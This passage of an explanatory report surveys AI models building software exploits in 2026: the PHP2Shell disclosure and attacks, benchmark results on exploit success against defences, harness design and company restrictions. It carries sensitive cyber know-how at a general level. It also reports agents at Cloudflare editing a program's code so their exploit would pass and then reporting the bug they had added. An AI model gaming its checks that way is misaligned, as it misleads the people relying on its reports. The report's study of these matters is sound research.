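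So people and models wrote the researchers' exploits together. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, and that it thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. Austin found a way to attack PHP within about two weeks of starting.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the problem to PHP's developers |
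| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon receives an apparent attack |
| 20 October | Identifiers for the flaws leak, without technical details; PHP brings its patch forward by a day |
| 20–21 October | Calif publishes a demonstration video by mistake, and copies spread |
| 21 October, morning | The software company Chainguard releases patched versions more than six hours early |
| 21 October, afternoon | PHP releases its patches, and widespread attempts follow |

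Chainguard's early release let anyone who noticed it compare the old and new versions, which is the method exploit_agent automates. But the attempt on 17 October came before any of the public leaks. Amazon does not know how that attacker learned of the flaw, or whether the attack would have worked on a real server. Somebody may have leaked the flaw privately, or an attacker may have found it independently, as OpenAI and Wiz had.

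Most of the early records show attempts rather than break-ins. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports requests from nine addresses in the first 48 hours, the earliest about 16 hours before the patch. The decoys only imitate a vulnerable server, so they could not show whether any of the attacks worked. Some probably failed. In November, Google described a flood of AI-written exploits that "are claimed to work but don't", and these also take up defenders' time.

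A week after the patch, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell to compromise 24 firewalls and break into a network connected to the US government. It is not known who or what wrote the hackers' exploit. They could have built it by hand, asked a model to build it from the patch, or adapted someone else's, and the attack could look the same to the victim in each case.

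## Why exploit building lagged, and which reasons remain

Researchers have given several reasons why models could find bugs long before they could reliably exploit them. An exploit takes many steps and must get past defences, success may be hard to check, and experts know things that models do not. In some cases, nobody asked the model for an exploit, or its maker did not allow one. Several tests from 2026 recorded how far models got after the first crash, which makes these explanations easier to judge.

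In November 2026, agents still found many more bugs than they exploited. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 real memory bugs from 53 open-source projects. The agents received only the compiled programs from before and after the fix, much as an attacker would after a software update. Codex running GPT-5.6 found the target bug in 88 cases and produced a working exploit in 20. Claude Opus 5 found 85 and produced 6 exploits, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 found 64 and produced none.

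These figures may overstate the agents' failures, because some of the 100 bugs may be impossible to exploit. But 22 of the programs were exploited by at least one agent, and on those 22, Claude got no further than a crash 13 times and Kimi 17 times, so at least for these two models, much of the gap is not due to unexploitable bugs.

### Many steps that all have to work

An attack on a well-defended program takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If failures are independent, the whole attack works about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 99% per step, it works about 90% of the time (0.99^10). A two-step task would improve much less, from 81% to 98%. A model that becomes a little more reliable could therefore get much better at building exploits without finding many more bugs.

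This calculation assumes that the model gets one attempt at each step. If it can test each step and retry once after a failure, a step with a 90% success rate fails only when both attempts fail, so it works 99% of the time. The whole attack's chance of success then rises from 35% to 90% with the same model. The benefit is even larger for a weak model. If each step works half the time, a single pass through all ten steps succeeds about once in 1,024 passes. A model that can test each step and keep its progress needs an average of 20 attempts at individual steps to complete all ten.

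Good harnesses already work this way. XBOW built its Chrome chain in separate stages, and Calif's researcher told Claude to check each stage with a debugger. In ExploitBench, the V8 test, models could submit partial work as often as they liked and learn which capabilities they had demonstrated. Lee and Brumley report that in its successful runs, Mythos Preview typically gained its first primitives within about 40 turns (a turn is one round of thinking and one tool use), could read and write memory inside V8's sandbox by turn 60, and finished the exploit between turns 110 and 200.

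Retrying helps only if the model has some chance of completing the step. The eight public models in ExploitBench had the same feedback and the same limit of 300 turns, but they stalled with very different numbers of turns left. Four could trigger bugs but rarely built primitives from them. The other four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, built primitives inside the engine but almost never escaped its sandbox. This looks more like failure at one or two steps the models could hardly ever complete than slight unreliability across many steps.

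More time did not help the weaker models either. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave two models six hours per task instead of the usual two. Opus 4.6 stopped gaining after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. Some models also gave up early. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on tasks with a two-hour limit, often because it had concluded that the bug was not exploitable.

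A wrong decision of this kind can end an attack that another model would complete. In one CyberBinGym task, all three agents produced the same type of crash in Apache Arrow, a data-processing library. Claude concluded that the bug could only be used to read memory, and Kimi found no useful way to overwrite anything. Codex changed the input so that the bug overwrote memory, worked out what the program would later do with the damaged data, and completed the exploit.

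Repeated runs can correct some of these decisions. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks. It produced an exploit in 11.7% of runs, and at least once for 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have produced an exploit for about 31% of them, so Codex would probably have failed some tasks however often it tried. Turning off the model's reasoning reduced its exploits on a set of 20 tasks from five to none, although mistakes with tools caused part of that drop.

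The number of steps in an exploit therefore explains some of the lag, especially for models that can already do each step some of the time. It should matter less as models become more reliable and harnesses check more steps. But it does not explain why older models stopped at the same kind of step even when they had time left.

### Tedious defences and hard barriers

Models often stalled at the steps that defences had made difficult. Carlini and colleagues argued in April that models were likely to weaken mainly the defences that make an attack tedious, not those that impose a hard barrier.

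If getting past a tedious defence takes 200 attempts of five minutes each, the roughly 17 hours of dull work may be enough to make a skilled person choose another target. A model can do it overnight, or faster with several copies. Automating the attempts does not help in the same way against a hard barrier, because the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt.

CyberBinGym contains an example of each. The researchers took the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, rebuilt them with standard protections and ran Codex again. In one program, Codex was unsure of a memory address, so it connected repeatedly until the attack worked. Another program used a secret check value to detect the overflow before Codex could exploit it. The program chose a new value for every connection, so Codex could not work it out piece by piece, and the attack that had worked without the protections failed.

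Codex exploited only two of the 20 hardened programs, but the protections may be only part of the reason. The repeated runs suggest that after exploiting a program once, Codex had about a 29% chance of exploiting it again in another run. Repeating the 20 tasks without new protections might therefore have produced about six exploits. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only seven successful runs. Wijayadi and colleagues also caution that ordinary variation and problems delivering the attack affected the result.

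ExploitGym includes a larger comparison. Wang and colleagues first tested each model with the optional defences off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks it had solved. The defences included random memory layouts and, for V8, the engine's own sandbox.

| Model | Ordinary programs, off → on | V8, off → on | Linux kernel, off → on | Total, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
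| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

Repeating only the successes exaggerates the effect of the defences here too, because a model that was lucky the first time may fail the second time for unrelated reasons. Even so, the models differ widely. With the defences on, Mythos Preview repeated 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 repeated 18%, and the four weakest models repeated none. Except for GPT-5.4's single kernel exploit, the defences stopped most of every model's attacks, but the better models got round them more often.

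Some of the surviving exploits got past defences that Carlini and colleagues would call hard barriers. For example, some agents used an information leak to defeat random memory layouts. A model that finds many bugs is more likely to find one that provides a suitable leak. Hard barriers still add work to an attack, but less than they did when an expert needed weeks to find each extra bug.

A model can score higher on a test with defences on than on another with defences off if the first test's bugs are more useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview gained full control with 18 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs (44%) with every standard V8 defence on, in the version without reminders. It succeeded on 38 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks (21%) with defences off. Many of the ExploitGym bugs came from automatic fuzzing, which often finds crashes of little use to an attacker. The two tests also gave models different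 information and time. We can therefore learn little about how well a defence works by comparing scores from different tests.

By September 2026, V8's defences no longer stopped the best model on the original test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen some of the test's bugs in training, so it built another test from 20 newer, serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39% on this test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limits on its runs.

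Familiarity with the old bugs may explain part of the drop from 100% to 39%. The new bugs may be harder, and OpenAI notes that some may not allow an attacker to run code. Astra also used two previously unknown bugs during the test. Mitigations still reduce the number of bugs that a model can turn into attacks, but they no longer prevent exploits entirely.

### Checking whether an exploit works

Difficulty in checking exploits is a weak explanation for the lag. Running an exploit usually shows whether it works, which gives models the feedback they need to improve a failed one. Exploits are therefore often easier to check than reports of logic bugs.

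Heelan, who had found the ksmbd bug with o3 in 2025, tested this idea in January 2026. He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. His Opus 4.5 agent had found the bug, so the models could not copy a published exploit for it. He set six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as starting another program, writing a file or connecting to the attacker's server.

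The agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took less than an hour. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. The agents first turned the bug into a general way to read and change the program's memory. They did this by reading the source code, using a debugger, and trying different approaches.

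In the hardest scenario, the exploit had to write chosen text to a file. Heelan had removed every file function from QuickJS, turned on several modern memory protections and added a sandbox that prevented the exploit from starting another program. GPT-5.2 found a way to chain seven calls to functions already in memory. This took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan was running at the same time.

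Automated tests checked the results, so no person had to judge them. When the goal was to start another program, for example, the test waited for a network connection that QuickJS could not normally make, and the exploit had worked if the connection arrived. Heelan argues that a task is ready for what he calls industrialisation when an agent can search for a solution without human help and a fast, accurate test can check it. Exploit development meets both conditions unusually well, so spending more on the model should produce more results.

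QuickJS is a much easier target than a browser. It has about a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan thinks it is at least ten times less complex. He also stresses that the agents used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit developers usually do, rather than inventing general ways to defeat them. His January experiments showed that models could build exploits against real defences on a small program, but he could only predict that they would manage larger ones. Four months later, ExploitBench provided evidence that they could exploit V8.

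An automatic test still needs careful design. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edited a program's source code so that their exploit would work, then reported the bug they had added. Other agents proved only that a function could run commands, as it was designed to do. Cloudflare now runs each proof of concept against the original code. Before reporting anything, the agent must also state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses.

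A test can also confirm that an attack worked without showing which bug it used. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured the secret flag in 210 tasks, but in 90 of these it used a different bug from the one it had been given. The difference would not matter to an attacker, but those 90 exploits would mislead a defender who wants to know how serious the given bug is. Wang and colleagues used other agents to check which bug each exploit used. In a sample of 58 runs, one agent agreed with human experts every time and the other in 56.

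Heelan's argument applies best to attacks that a model can develop offline. An agent can crash its own copy of a browser thousands of times, then use the finished exploit once. Inside a victim's network, a wrong action may alert the defenders and end the attack. Heelan therefore considers his experiments weaker evidence about break-ins than about exploit development. Exploits are easy to check, which probably helps explain why models improved so quickly at building them in 2026.

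### Expert knowledge and the harness

Experts made decisive contributions in several earlier cases. One expert supplied the idea that got Bajaj and colleagues' agent past a Linux kernel check, and Calif's researchers worked out how to deal with Apple's new memory protection. But a good harness can do some of what an expert does, such as storing earlier results, requiring tests and restarting a stuck search, so it is unclear how much of the experts' contribution was knowledge that the model lacked.

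OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could identify bugs and build primitives in Chromium and Firefox, but the model did not produce a working full chain by itself in the company's tests. In August, XBOW's researcher used the same model to build a Chrome chain in six days. XBOW's result shows that the model could do much of the work, and that something in XBOW's setup supplied what was missing from OpenAI's tests, which could have been the researcher's knowledge, the harness, more computing time or access to different bugs.

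There is good evidence that the harness matters for finding bugs. Cloudflare reports that a single run with its original instructions found only about half the bugs that several runs would find. Its full harness divides the search into narrow tasks, saves the results and uses one model to challenge another's findings. Different models also found different bugs in the same code, so Cloudflare designed the harness to make swapping models easy.

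Agents may also fail because they lack equipment. Cloudflare lets them request anything they need, and they have made more than 25,000 requests across 128 repositories. One agent asked for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm a proof of concept. Someone who saw only the unfinished result might have concluded that the agent lacked the skill to go further.

Niels Provos, a security researcher, makes an even stronger case for the harness in an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. In 1998, he had introduced the OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview later found. He reproduced that discovery with his own harness and ordinary Claude models, although he had to steer the early work and already knew where the bug was. The improved harness then found new flaws in four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, GLM 5.1, a model whose weights anyone can download,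 found an 18-year-old flaw.

Provos also found that a smaller model could not run his harness at all. To learn whether the flaw found by GLM 5.1 was exploitable, he switched to the stronger Opus 4.7 and guided the analysis himself. His results suggest that the harness can substitute for a restricted model in finding bugs, but exploitation still required a stronger model and an expert.

ExploitBench gives a more direct comparison for exploits, in which changing the model made far more difference than changing the harness. Lee and Brumley tested models with a plain harness, then added reminders to submit partial work and keep going. They also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex. Across 41 bugs, GPT-5.5 never gained full control with the plain harness, with or without reminders, and did so on one bug with Codex. Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 with the plain harness.

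The reminders did affect earlier steps, with mixed results. The number of bugs from which GPT-5.5 built a primitive inside the engine rose from 13 to 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Codex also reduced the average cost of a GPT-5.5 run from $51 to $10. However, the reminders and Codex were fairly small changes to the harness. Lee and Brumley did not test a harness like XBOW's, in which many agents work on different parts of a chain, so a better harness could matter more than they found.

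Finding some kinds of bug now takes hardly any expertise. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free AI models. Otto did not understand some of the terms in the models' instructions. One model suggested looking at plugins that manage files. The plugin Otto chose runs on more than 40,000 sites, and a third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours.

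The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, which lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes. Exploiting one does not involve controlling memory, defeating a sandbox or combining several bugs. Otto's experience is strong evidence that models can supply the knowledge needed to find a simple web flaw, but we can infer little from it about whether a beginner could direct a model through a browser exploit chain.

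Newer models have also taken over more of the expert's work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and built a complete exploit chain that ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could do this kind of work on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

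Outside tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra still fails against hard targets more often than it succeeds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware, in which a model may have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one. Astra succeeded in 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Expertise may still matter for these, but the results do not show whether an expert's advice would have been enough to solve them.

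### Models that may not write exploits

Exploit writing can also remain human work because a company prevents its models from doing it. OpenAI tested how often its models would complete requests for exploit chains, login bypasses and other advanced attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, or 2.0% with the safeguards relaxed for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less often, completed 95%.

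Most of that difference probably comes from willingness, because the two models were much closer in ability. The specialised version did better on ExploitGym, but ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol with approved access did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit.

Wang and colleagues measured the same effect with GPT-5.5, which exploited 120 bugs with OpenAI's filters off and none with the default filters on. The filters blocked 88% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest never got beyond exploring the target. Models can also refuse because of their training, even without filters. GPT-5.4 did so 36 times in the same test, and each refusal counted as a failure to write an exploit.

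Refusals can change how researchers report a bug. Provos asked for a working exploit to confirm that the flaw GLM 5.1 had found was critical, but the model declined to complete one. He still had enough evidence to call the flaw high severity.

OpenAI requires approved users to verify their identity, accept monitoring, sign legal statements and do only authorised work. Software makers also set rules through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Carlini and colleagues studied closed-source products offline and followed each programme's terms. A researcher may therefore be allowed to find and report a flaw but not to use an exploit against a live system.

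Disclosure rules can also delay what the public learns about exploits. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could discuss only the simplest exploits because most of the flaws were still unpatched. Under their policy of 90 days plus 45, a report sent that month could stay private until late August or September. Until then, outsiders might know that a model had found a bug but not that it had also exploited it.

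Unlike the technical reasons, these restrictions do not necessarily weaken as models improve. OpenAI placed stronger safeguards on GPT-6 Astra because of its ability to write exploits. At launch in September, the general version could review and patch code but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI planned to give approved defenders wider access in the following weeks. Other users could still need a person to build exploits, even when using the model that was best at it.

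### Successes that reach the public

Most accounts of AI-built exploits come from companies that sell models or security services, and they describe projects that worked. Tests like ExploitGym help correct for this because they record every failure. If a company had published only Mythos Preview's 157 successes and left out its 741 failures, readers would have seen plenty of impressive examples but couldn't have estimated the success rate.

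Commercial interests also affect the argument about models and harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models and tend to emphasise what a new model can do. Provos wants people to use his free harness and stresses how much it achieves with ordinary models. Any of them may be right about their own results, but each has chosen evidence that suits what they offer. Lee and Brumley's comparison is more useful because it varied both the model and the harness, although Brumley works for Bugcrowd, a security company.

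University researchers designed ExploitGym, but its named contributors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In describing those tests, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Nobody has reported how much the file helped. The file is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Mythos Preview's 157 exploits and Opus 4.6's 15, but it makes the comparison with GPT-5.5's 120 less certain.

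Older tests could also hide differences between models that scored near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both did so on many of the cybersecurity tests first used to compare them. Only harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, made it clear that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Someone relying on the earlier scores could have concluded that Anthropic was exaggerating.

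Publishing the method helps readers judge a success. heise online's *AI and Security* contrasts Heelan's experiments, for which he released the prompts and tools, with reports of attacks that readers have to take on trust. Heelan also asked AI companies to use a very large, stated number of tokens on hard targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many exploits they got, even if they got none.

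Companies sometimes publish their models' failures, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview's remote attacks on Linux and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol's browser tests. But these results can also serve a company's interests. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued for broad public access partly on the grounds that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.
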